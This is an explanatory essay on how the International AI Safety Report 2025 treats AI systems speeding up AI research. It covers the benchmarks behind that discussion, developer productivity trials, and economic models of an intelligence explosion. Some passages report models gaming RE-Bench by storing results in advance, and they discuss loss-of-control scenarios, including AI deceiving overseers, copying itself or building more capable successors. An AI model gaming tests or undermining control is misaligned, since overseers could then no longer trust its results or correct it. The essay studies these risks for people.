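# The International AI Safety Report 2025 on AI systems speeding up AI research

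## What the January 2025 report said about AI doing AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of designing, training and improving AI systems. Much of it is programming, preparing data and running experiments, and AI systems can now do some of that work. AI R&D automation means AI systems doing part or all of AI R&D. This could create a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement, because each new system would help researchers more than the last. The strength of such a loop would depend on two quantities. The research speed-up is how many times faster research work goes with AI than without it. The progress speed-up is how many times faster AI capabilities grow as a result. It may be much smaller than the research speed-up, because a researcher who writes the code for an experiment in half the time still has to wait for the experiment to run.

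The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) devotes about one page of more than two hundred to AI systems speeding up AI research. The rest surveys the scientific evidence on what AI can do, its risks and technical methods for reducing them. The project began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared and independent account of the science. Britain, as host, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to deliver it, according to the British government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Bengio, a Turing Award winner, is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The UN climate panel's report inspired the project, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). An interim version came out in May 2024. The full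 report followed on 29 January 2025, shortly before an AI summit in Paris, and draws on evidence published before 5 December 2024.

Ninety-six experts contributed to the report. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated some of them to an advisory panel, a separate group of researchers wrote the report, and another group served as senior advisers. In the launch publicity, Mila loosely describes all 96 as nominees, and the British government's page rounds the number up to 100. The writers had full discretion over the content, although AI companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed it. They recommended no policies. They stated that they still disagreed on questions "minor and major", and according to a disclaimer, the text does not represent the views of Bengio or any other individual contributor. A cautious sentence in the report may therefore record a disagreement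 among its writers, and is not a sign that they all thought the matter unimportant.

### What drives progress, and how fast

The report covers only general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, and not narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones. The best-known general-purpose systems are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of making a model, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions on enormous amounts of text or other data. Developers then fine-tune the model with selected examples and feedback. They are also turning these models into AI agents, which plan and act over many steps, using software tools, with little human oversight.

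The two training inputs that matter most here are compute and algorithmic efficiency. Compute is the computing resources used to train and run AI systems and to carry out experiments. The International AI Safety Report 2025 estimated that the compute used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method yields from a given amount of compute. The report estimated that this had been growing about threefold a year, but marked that figure as less certain. The figure comes from language models, where the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved roughly every eight months since 2012, equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year.

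The two rates multiply, so on these figures a developer with four times the compute and methods three times as efficient can do what would have taken twelve times the compute a year earlier. This does not make a model twelve times as capable, because the link from resources to useful abilities is much looser. The two inputs grow for different reasons. Companies got more compute mainly by buying more chips, since the computing power that a dollar buys was rising only about 1.35-fold a year. Efficiency rises when somebody finds a better method and makes it work. If AI systems took over research work, the effect would therefore probably appear first in algorithmic efficiency, and the report discusses the subject in section 1.3.4, the part of the capabilities chapter about algorithms.

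The International AI Safety Report 2025 said that AI capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years. It found both the evidence and expert opinion compatible with each trajectory, and gave no probabilities for them. Experts disagreed most about whether more compute and data, together with refinements of existing methods, would overcome the weaknesses of current systems. This disagreement also shapes opinion on automated research.

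### The passage on AI doing AI research

The passage has its own heading, "Capability progress from applying AI systems to AI development", and consists of one long paragraph and a chart. It first says that developers increasingly use general-purpose AI to automate and accelerate AI R&D and that the effects on the pace of progress are "understudied", then describes the uses.

Two of them concern narrow AI, which had already helped to improve algorithms and to design the latest AI chips. The others concern language models:

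- Programming is the most widespread use. Elsewhere the report cites studies of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, that found productivity gains anywhere from 8% to 56%, and a 2024 survey in which 63% of professional developers used AI tools in their work. These figures describe software developers in general, not AI researchers.
- Models write and improve prompts, the instructions that other models receive, and help to choose training settings.
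- Models replace human feedback in fine-tuning. Traditionally people mark a model's good and bad answers, and this can take thousands of contracted workers. Another model can do some of the marking.
- Models select training data, for instance by rating the quality of candidate texts so that developers keep the better ones.
- Recent prototypes propose new research ideas.

In its discussion of data shortages, the report describes a related use of AI, in which developers train models partly on text that models have written. OpenAI's o1, a model from September 2024, improved at reasoning and programming largely by learning from its own worked solutions, with training used to identify which lines of reasoning had succeeded. This works well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It was unclear whether it would work in a field like medical research, where checking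 a result can take months or years of experiments.

None of these items measures speed. Developers' use of a model to filter data shows that the model is good enough, or cheap enough, for the job, but not how much longer the project would have taken without it or whether the next generation of AI arrived any sooner. The passage then cites stronger evidence from two tests of AI agents on machine-learning engineering and a set of interviews with AI researchers, but this also concerns the research work rather than the pace of progress. The passage ends with a call for more research on the overall effect, and stopping there seems right to me given the evidence available.

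The report neither forecasts nor models an acceleration. It gives no estimate of the research speed-up or the progress speed-up, no date by which AI might do most AI research, and no scenario in which it does. Its numerical projections carry past trends forward. It projects that by the end of 2026 leading developers will train models with roughly 100 times the compute of 2023's largest, and it calculates a 27-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency as 3 × 3 × 3. This method assumes a constant rate, so it can't account for AI help that grows over time. The executive summary does not discuss acceleration.

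Section 1.3.4 gives some reasons for doubting that more research output would quickly lead to more capable AI, although it does not apply them to automation. Some new methods show their full benefit only at large scale, so they are hard to spot in small experiments. New methods also have to run well on existing hardware and fit into existing infrastructure. Large conceptual breakthroughs are too rare for past trends to help much in predicting the next one. An AI system that produced many good ideas would face the same obstacles, unless it could also find ways around them.

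### What had changed since May 2024

The interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), covered the same question in four sentences. It said general-purpose AI "might be deployed" to automate and accelerate AI R&D; eight months later, the full report said "increasingly deployed". The interim version already listed most of the uses: improving algorithms and prompts, programming, replacing human-made fine-tuning data, and selecting training data. The full report added chip design, training settings and proposing research ideas, along with the tests and interviews.

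The conclusion also changed slightly. The May 2024 version said the effect on progress was becoming harder to predict as capabilities grew, while the International AI Safety Report 2025 called it understudied. The later wording is more practical because it treats the uncertainty as a gap that researchers could fill, but neither version says whether the effect is likely to be large or small.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* put the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at between 1.5-fold and threefold, and the full report put it at threefold. This change is not evidence of an acceleration, because both reports give the same halving time of eight months for language models. The difference seems to come from how the evidence was summarised. The estimate for growth in training compute remained fourfold a year.

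### The Chair's note on o3

After the report was written but before it was published, OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note about them at the front of the report. o3 did markedly better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and on some it beat many but not all human experts. On one test of abstract reasoning, it reached a level that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach.

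Bengio took the results as evidence that the pace of progress might stay high or even increase, partly because they suggested that developers could get further gains by letting a model use more compute on each problem, on top of the compute spent in training. He also wrote that the results underscored the need to understand how developers' growing use of AI may affect the speed of AI development. Programming and scientific reasoning are a large part of what AI researchers do. But test scores don't establish that AI will speed up research, which is very open-ended work. Bengio noted that there was no public information about how o3 performed in the real world, particularly on more open-ended tasks.

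### Why the pace mattered for risk

AI research by AI systems matters most in section 2.2.3, on loss of control. The report defines this as hypothetical scenarios in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It focuses on cases where a system actively undermines control. To do this, a system must have the necessary capabilities and use them, either because someone designed or instructed it to or because it is misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against the intentions of its developers and users. Experts agreed that the systems of the time were not capable enough, but disagreed widely about later ones. Some thought loss of control within several years was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but wanted to take it seriously because the stakes were so high.

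A table in that section lists ten capabilities that researchers had proposed as dangerous in certain combinations. They include deception, persuasion, offensive hacking, the ability to make copies of oneself, and "AI development", defined as the ability to "modify itself or develop other AI systems with augmented capabilities". The report notes that AI development can enable other capabilities on the list. A system that is poor at hacking but good at building AI could, in principle, build a successor that is good at hacking. But the report found no consensus on which combinations would be dangerous, and the answer would depend partly on the safeguards around the system.

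The International AI Safety Report 2025 says that if progress is extremely rapid, one cannot rule out that AI will gain capabilities sufficient for loss of control within the next several years. If progress is slower, the report judges this unlikely. The risk therefore depends heavily on which of the three trajectories occurs. Automating AI R&D might produce the fastest one, but so might scaling. The section on loss of control refers back to the capabilities chapter for the pace of progress, and that chapter does not study how much AI contributes to AI research. Readers therefore cannot work out from the two how likely the fastest trajectory is, or how much automation adds to that likelihood.

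This presents governments with what the report calls the "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early, on thin evidence, may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait for strong evidence, a risk may arrive before society has prepared for it. The report's example of a sudden change is academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. On loss of control, the report says that if progress were extremely rapid and misalignment were often hard to detect, waiting until the danger was clear might not leave enough time to prepare. Faster progress would make the dilemma worse by shortening the time between the first firm evidence and when that evidence is needed.

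The report describes one partial solution, which is to prepare measures in advance that take effect only if specified warning signs appear. For AI R&D automation, these signs would have to come largely from inside the companies, where developers use their own systems, sometimes before the public can. The report notes that very little is publicly known about this internal use, and that companies often share only limited information about their systems, especially before a wide release.

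## The tests and interviews the report relied on

Some of the evidence the *International AI Safety Report* cites on AI doing AI research is weaker than the report's wording suggests, and most of the scores are well out of date.

### RE-Bench: research engineering against the clock

The most direct evidence comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems that Wijk and colleagues published in 2024. They worked with METR, a research nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. METR designed the problems to capture some of the most challenging parts of frontier AI research, according to its *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), which describes the same test on a Chinese model.

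Each problem starts with a program that works but could work better. For example, the goal might be to make neural network code run faster. The agent reads the code, changes something, runs it, and uses a scoring command to see whether the change helped. It repeats this until time runs out. The original program scores 0, and an expert's solution, which took much longer than eight hours to prepare, scores 1. METR also looks for cheating, because some models have made code appear faster by storing the results in advance.

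For comparison, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 people with professional machine-learning experience. It recruited the participants from graduate programmes, its professional networks and its job applicants. METR asked them to reach a good score within two hours and the best score they could within eight. Their average score after eight hours was 0.64. METR allowed them to use language models, so the results don't compare AI with people working without it.

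The report gives two different accounts of the results. According to the caption of its chart, agents released in 2024 did better than the experts when both had two hours or less, and the experts did better with eight hours or more. According to the main text, agents performed about as well as humans on tasks that typically take engineers eight hours, better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones.

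The caption describes RE-Bench correctly. Humans and AI agents work on the same problems, and METR compares the scores they reach within different time budgets, rather than using separate sets of short and long tasks. The main text also somewhat overstates the AI agents' eight-hour performance by calling it comparable to that of humans, since the caption puts the humans ahead at that point.

The experiment supports only the narrower of the two accounts, that agents made quick gains on hard problems and people overtook them by continuing to improve. In the other account, agents beat experts on every task shorter than a working day, which would let a laboratory hand over a large part of its engineering at once. People accomplish little in the first two hours because they need time to get their bearings, according to the introduction to *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast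 interview with METR's Neev Parikh. A researcher who has worked on the same code for months already knows it, so the agents' lead at two hours probably overstates their advantage in a real laboratory.

The time budgets also mean different things for agents and people. METR gave DeepSeek-R1 a two-hour budget by running four half-hour attempts and keeping the best. Attempt lengths varied by model, and o1 worked in two-hour attempts when the budget was long enough. An agent with an eight-hour budget might therefore never have worked for eight hours on one solution. METR estimated human scores beyond eight hours in a similar way, using the best of two experts' attempts for 16 hours and the best of four for 32. Nobody worked for 32 hours, and a person who did might have scored higher or lower than the estimate.

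METR also noted that asking people to do well at both two and eight hours may have lowered their scores at both points, because they had to balance quick gains against slower strategies. When METR tested DeepSeek-R1, it dropped one of the seven problems, a small experiment on scaling laws (how performance changes with a model's size or training resources). Models often did well on that problem by picking lucky numbers, and keeping the best of many attempts rewards luck.

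### The result for o1

In its chapter on capabilities, the *International AI Safety Report* adds that OpenAI's o1 made some progress on two of seven difficult AI R&D tasks but did not fully succeed at them. This result seems to come from o1-preview, an earlier and weaker model. The September 2024 edition of OpenAI's *o1 system card*, which describes the model's safety testing, reports that an agent built on o1-preview made "non-trivial progress" on two of the seven tasks. The agent did somewhat worse than the best public model of the time, although slow access to o1-preview made the comparison imprecise.

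METR received o1-preview on 3 September and stopped testing on 9 September. It thought the results understated the model's abilities, because few of the agent's remaining failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits. Better scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands, see the results and try again, could perhaps have fixed many of them.

METR later tested an early version of o1 itself. The December edition of OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports that, on a broader set of tasks, the model performed about as well as humans given two hours per task. METR judged that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the agent used its tools incorrectly. The METR section of that edition gives no score for AI R&D.

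The seven tasks match those in RE-Bench in number and description. If they are the same tasks, the o1-preview result is an early RE-Bench result and doesn't add independent evidence.

### RE-Bench scores since then

Agents have improved a lot on these problems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page compiles success rates from logs that METR released for its work on time horizons, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 97% of its attempts, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, in 62%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 45%, and xAI's Grok 4 in about 44%.

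These figures measure how often a model passed a threshold, so they aren't comparable with the human average of 0.64, which is a score on a continuous scale. RE-Bench was once a hard test, but one model now passes it 97% of the time, which leaves little room to measure stronger models, including those Anthropic has released since.

In its account of DeepSeek-R1, METR described all the tasks in its test suite, which included RE-Bench, as easier than the work needed to automate AI R&D, so the high scores don't mean that AI can now do 97% of AI research. METR regarded failure on the tasks as good evidence that a model lacked dangerous abilities, and success as much weaker evidence that it had them. On that view, the high scores have removed one reason to think that AI models lack dangerous abilities.

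### MLE-bench: AI agents in Kaggle competitions

The report's passage on AI R&D also says that a recent system "performed competitively with typical human teams" in real-world AI engineering competitions. Readers can check that claim against *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), which turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into a test for AI agents. Kaggle is a website where teams compete to build the most accurate predictive model from a given dataset. One of the competitions was about how quickly mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 degrade, and another was about detecting ink in ancient scrolls.

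An agent gets the competition's description and data, one graphics processor (GPU) and 24 hours. It must train a model and submit that model's predictions, and may not write in answers from its own knowledge. A program grades the predictions and finds where they would have placed on the human leaderboard. Under the medal rule, which follows Kaggle's, the top 40% earn at least a bronze medal in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 in those with 250 to 999, and the top 10% in those with 1,000 or more.

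The best agent combined o1-preview with AIDE, scaffolding built for Kaggle competitions. It won a medal in 16.9% of attempts, and more than half of those medals were gold. A medal requires much better than typical performance, so the median team is a better comparison. The agent beat the median in only 29.4% of attempts, while a typical team would do so about half the time. About one in six attempts produced no valid submission. Excluding those raises the share to roughly 36%, still well short of half. On these numbers, the report's statement was too strong.

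The comparison with humans is rough because human teams often had weeks or months, while the agents could use newer methods than many of the original competitors had. More attempts helped the agents a lot, and o1-preview won a medal in 34.1% of competitions when any of eight attempts could count. More time helped less, raising the medal rate of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 8.7% with 24 hours to 11.8% with 100 hours.

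Extra hardware hardly helped GPT-4o. It won medals in 9.1% of attempts with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, differences within the margin of error. Chan and colleagues read several of the logs and found no sign that the agent had tried to use the second GPU. Agents also ended their own runs early by giving commands that overloaded the machine. This is a serious weakness for AI research, because much of the work is deciding how to use scarce compute.

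Models might also have seen the winning solutions in training. Chan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise, and GPT-4o's medal rate fell only from 8.5% to 8.4%. They found no evidence that memorisation had inflated its scores, but they could not rule out subtler effects or say whether the same was true of later models.

Medal rates have risen a great deal since. According to *The FM Agent* (2025), FM Agent won medals in 43.56% of attempts across all 75 competitions. Every medal requires a place in the top 40%, so FM Agent must have beaten the median at least as often as it won medals, and probably in more than half of its attempts. The report's claim about typical human teams was therefore roughly true by October 2025, nine months after publication.

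*EurekAgent* (June 2026) reports a higher medal rate, 85.71%, which needs more caution. It represents six medals in seven competitions, with one attempt at each, and the seven came from the 22 that Chan and colleagues had rated least complex. One more failure would have cut the rate to 71%, and the result doesn't show how the system would do on all 75 competitions.

Even a perfect score would leave much of AI research untested, because Kaggle's organisers supply a clear problem, clean data and a measure of success. Chan and colleagues point out that real AI R&D may have no clear problem statement, and that working out the right data and measure is part of the work.

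### What eight researchers told Epoch AI

The International AI Safety Report 2025 argues that AI's skill at engineering is especially important because engineering takes up the most time in AI R&D. It cites *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), for which Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each on behalf of the research group Epoch AI. Four had experience developing either large language models at leading companies or leading open-source models. The others worked on subjects such as new algorithms and interpretability, the study of how models work inside.

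All eight participants described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. Six also stressed planning and choosing hypotheses, which seemed to take little time but could decide whether a project was worth doing. The more senior participants said they did less engineering because they spent more time managing others. Owen did not measure how participants spent their time. He called their estimates approximate and speculative, and suggested recording researchers' screens to get real figures. The interviews support the claim that engineering takes a lot of time. It plausibly takes the most time, but eight interviews can't establish that.

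The participants agreed about what AI would automate first. Over the next five years they expected it to concentrate on writing and debugging code, and not on forming hypotheses or interpreting results. They disagreed about how far it would go:

- Two expected agents to carry out whole experiments from a description in ordinary language. By their own accounts of their time, this could automate half or more of their work.
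- Four expected coding assistants to become more useful while few tasks became fully automatic.
- Two expected only a modest effect. One participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

Owen also asked what it would mean if an agent could pass particular tests. In one, the agent had to replace a language model's attention mechanism, which relates words to each other, with a more efficient version and measure the result. Five of the eight thought that an agent able to do such work would significantly accelerate AI R&D. One said it would automate 60% of their time, and another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

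This disagreement was partly about how research works. The two pessimists could accept that AI would pass the tests and still doubt that this would help much. One argued that researchers come to understand a new idea well enough to debug it later by writing the code themselves and noticing each decision along the way. Another concern was reliability, because if an agent reports that a new design failed, the researcher has to find out whether the design was bad or the agent made a mistake, which may take as long as doing the work. The later RE-Bench scores support the optimists' view of what agents can do, but they don't resolve either objection.

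A year later, in August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed a larger group of 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe risks from AI. This shows that the concern was common among leading researchers, but it does not measure any speed-up.

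### Whether AI makes programmers faster

Five of Owen's eight participants suggested a different kind of test, measuring how much more productive researchers become when they use AI tools. The closest evidence in the *International AI Safety Report* is a range of gains from GitHub Copilot that combines one study's 8–22% with another's 56%. The report adds that inexperienced developers generally benefit more, which is a reason not to apply the higher figure to experts at AI companies. Measures of output can also mislead, because AI may produce longer code, or people may split their work into more pieces, without getting more done.

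METR ran a stricter test in 2025. It recruited 16 developers who had an average of five years' experience with the mature open-source projects they worked on, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although both the developers and experts had predicted that they would take less time.

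In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) gives these estimates, in which a negative number means that AI saved time:

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
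| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in task time makes work about 1.2 times as fast, and a 4% cut makes it about 1.04 times as fast. Both of the later intervals include zero, so the trial alone doesn't establish that AI helped.

METR believes the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were being left out of the experiment. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

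Agents also made task times difficult to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and then struggled to say how long the original task had taken. METR concluded that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much faster. It can't rely on developers' own estimates of the speedup, since the first trial showed how unreliable these could be.

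METR is now considering shorter, better-paid experiments and a return to fixed tasks that developers do not choose. Another option is to assign each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but make it even harder to recruit the developers who rely on AI most.

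## Why experts disagree about whether automated research would sharply speed up progress

The *International AI Safety Report* describes a general disagreement over whether more compute, more data and refinements of existing methods will be enough, but no separate disagreement about AI R&D automation.

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), are among those who think current methods could be enough for broadly human-level AI on most cognitive tasks. The main evidence for their view is that scaling laws have held across million-fold to billion-fold increases in compute. Critics such as Yann LeCun, Melanie Mitchell and Judea Pearl argue that current systems rely partly on memorisation and lack common sense, causal reasoning or an understanding of the physical world, and that fixing this may take new concepts.

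Experts on both sides had evidence. Models trained on text stating that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany sometimes failed to identify him when asked who the ninth Chancellor was. But the best scores on MATH, a test of mathematical word problems, rose from about 5% to 94.8% in three years. Lists of model failures also go out of date quickly, as the later RE-Bench scores show.

How much automated research would speed up progress depends partly on whether further progress needs new concepts. If scaling and refinement are enough, most of the remaining work is engineering, which AI already does well. If new concepts are needed, AI that only does engineering would speed up work that isn't the bottleneck. The more specific arguments about automating AI R&D come from other work, much of which uses models from growth economics.

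### The feedback argument

Economists can describe the feedback loop with a standard model of innovation, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research.

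While humans do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI can do all of the research, then on a fixed stock of chips, methods that are twice as efficient let a company run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress keeps accelerating if λ/β exceeds 1. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes the growth rate about 15% higher. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, each doubling makes it about 7% lower, and progress gradually slows.

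Past data give a rough idea of this ratio. When efficiency grows steadily, extra research effort just offsets the growing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collects estimates for several fields, all but the last from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of λ/β |
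|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the crudest. It divides a typical 28% yearly gain in efficiency by the roughly 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Computer vision is the most relevant field because, like language models, it relies on deep learning. Its range runs from slowdown to strong acceleration, and would be wider if it accounted for doubts about Epoch's measure of research effort, which is the number of people publishing on the subject.

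Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures by judgement. They first raised their guess to between 1 and 4, because efficiency data don't capture new abilities or improvements made after training. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while compute was growing fast. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips, at 30–60% if society did nothing to slow it. The estimate depends heavily on the upward adjustment, since halving Epoch's 1.4 to account for fixed hardware, without first raising it, would give 0.7.

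Even a ratio below 1 could bring a burst of progress, because a company could run far more AI researchers than the number of people it now employs. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling of software capacity takes a month. With a ratio of 0.7, each further doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but capacity still grows about 30-fold in the first year. They consider that roughly today's pace of progress from software and hardware combined. With a ratio of 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 8 days.

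In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden guess there is about a 60% chance of such an explosion compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of it compressing more than ten.

### Work that AI doesn't speed up

The feedback argument assumes that AI does all the research. If it does only part, the rest soon sets the pace. When AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and leaves the remainder unchanged, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

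1/((1−f) + f/s)

One researcher Owen interviewed thought that capable agents would automate work that took up 60% of the researcher's time. If AI did that work ten times as fast, f would be 0.6 and s would be 10. The automated work would then take 6% of the original total time and the remaining work would still take 40%, so the research speed-up would be 1/0.46, or about 2.2. Infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 2.5.

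Something like this has happened in ordinary software development. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active a year earlier. Commits, the batches of changes developers record, rose by 40% with autocomplete and by 180% once developers also used agents, including autonomous ones. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use did not.

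Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a value below 1 means that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. The comparison with AI research is loose. Developers may put more changes into each release, and a laboratory testing an idea doesn't need to find customers for it. But the study does show that inferring a progress speed-up from the amount of code AI writes would be misleading.

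The usual reply is that f will rise above 0.6. Raising it to 0.9 in the formula above, with s still at 10, increases the speed-up from 2.2 to 5.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a growth model in which research tasks depend on one another, but the share that only humans can do shrinks as the technology improves. In the model, acceleration depends partly on how quickly that share shrinks.

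I find this reply partly convincing, since AI has already moved from completing lines of code to running experiments. But AI may not shrink the share evenly. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where results are easy to check, as in making existing code run faster, and less with designing new model architectures. Progress could then speed up only until the easy gains run out. For example, a program that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can get at most twice as fast.

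### Experiments need compute

The other main objection applies even if AI can do every task. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting. According to an Epoch estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 R&D compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

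How much a shortage of compute would slow automated research depends on whether labour can replace compute, for instance by designing better experiments so that fewer are needed. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies responded by shifting heavily towards compute, the two are probably good substitutes.

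Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their economic model. The first counted all research compute alike and gave an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would let AI labour make up for a shortage of chips. The second counted how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Those experiments needed more compute as the models grew, and the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In that case, extra researchers would add almost nothing without extra experiments, and explosive progress with a fixed supply of chips would require ideas to become easier to find as methods improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

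The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their results inconclusive.

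Eth and Davidson offer several reasons why compute might not be a hard limit:

- More efficient algorithms make each experiment cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
- Small experiments can predict large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.
- AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear.
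- Work on prompts and scaffolding needs relatively little compute.

The first reply works only if useful experiments can stay the same size. If they have to grow with the largest models, efficiency gains make experiments and models cheaper in the same proportion, so a company can afford no more near-frontier experiments than before. Much therefore depends on how well small experiments can substitute for large ones. Eth and Davidson acknowledge the problem and call the question open.

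A related obstacle is that training a new model can take months. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run took two months and each later one took three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. But shorter runs use up efficiency gains that would otherwise go into better models.

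### From faster research to faster progress

Compute growth also contributes to progress directly, and automating research doesn't immediately produce more chips. The following illustration starts from the report's rates, a 12-fold yearly gain made up of fourfold from compute and threefold from algorithmic efficiency. If algorithmic progress went twice as fast, efficiency would grow ninefold and the combined gain would be 36-fold. Measured on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps mean equal multiples, that is a 44% increase in the growth rate:

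(ln 4 + 2 ln 3)/(ln 4 + ln 3) ≈ 1.44

A year's worth of progress would then take a little over eight months. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast without faster growth in compute, algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.6 times as fast.

Unlike a one-off gain of this kind, an acceleration that feeds itself would continue without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI was to causing one, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI R&D at least 15% more productive. From the gains that AI engineers reported, they estimated that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Such reports are weak evidence, because developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed. Cunningham and colleagues also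 see signs that the figure is rising, and do not rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

Better AI brings in more money to buy chips, so compute need not stay fixed for long. However, AI could become much better at optimising algorithms without improving as quickly at other useful work. Progress inside the laboratory would then accelerate much more than progress in the wider economy.

### Where some of the report's contributors stand

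Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to the report, and Sayash Kapoor, one of its writers, make the best-known sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI could speed up research on AI methods, but point out that AI development already relies heavily on AI. They expect automation to increase gradually, without a distinct moment when self-improvement takes off. They also separate progress in methods from building products and getting people to use them, which they expect to be slower and to take decades. Someone could therefore accept that AI will speed up its own improvement and still agree with them that its economic effects will take decades.

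Later in 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change. The two sides still disagreed about timing, but they agreed that an intelligence explosion conducted in secret would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

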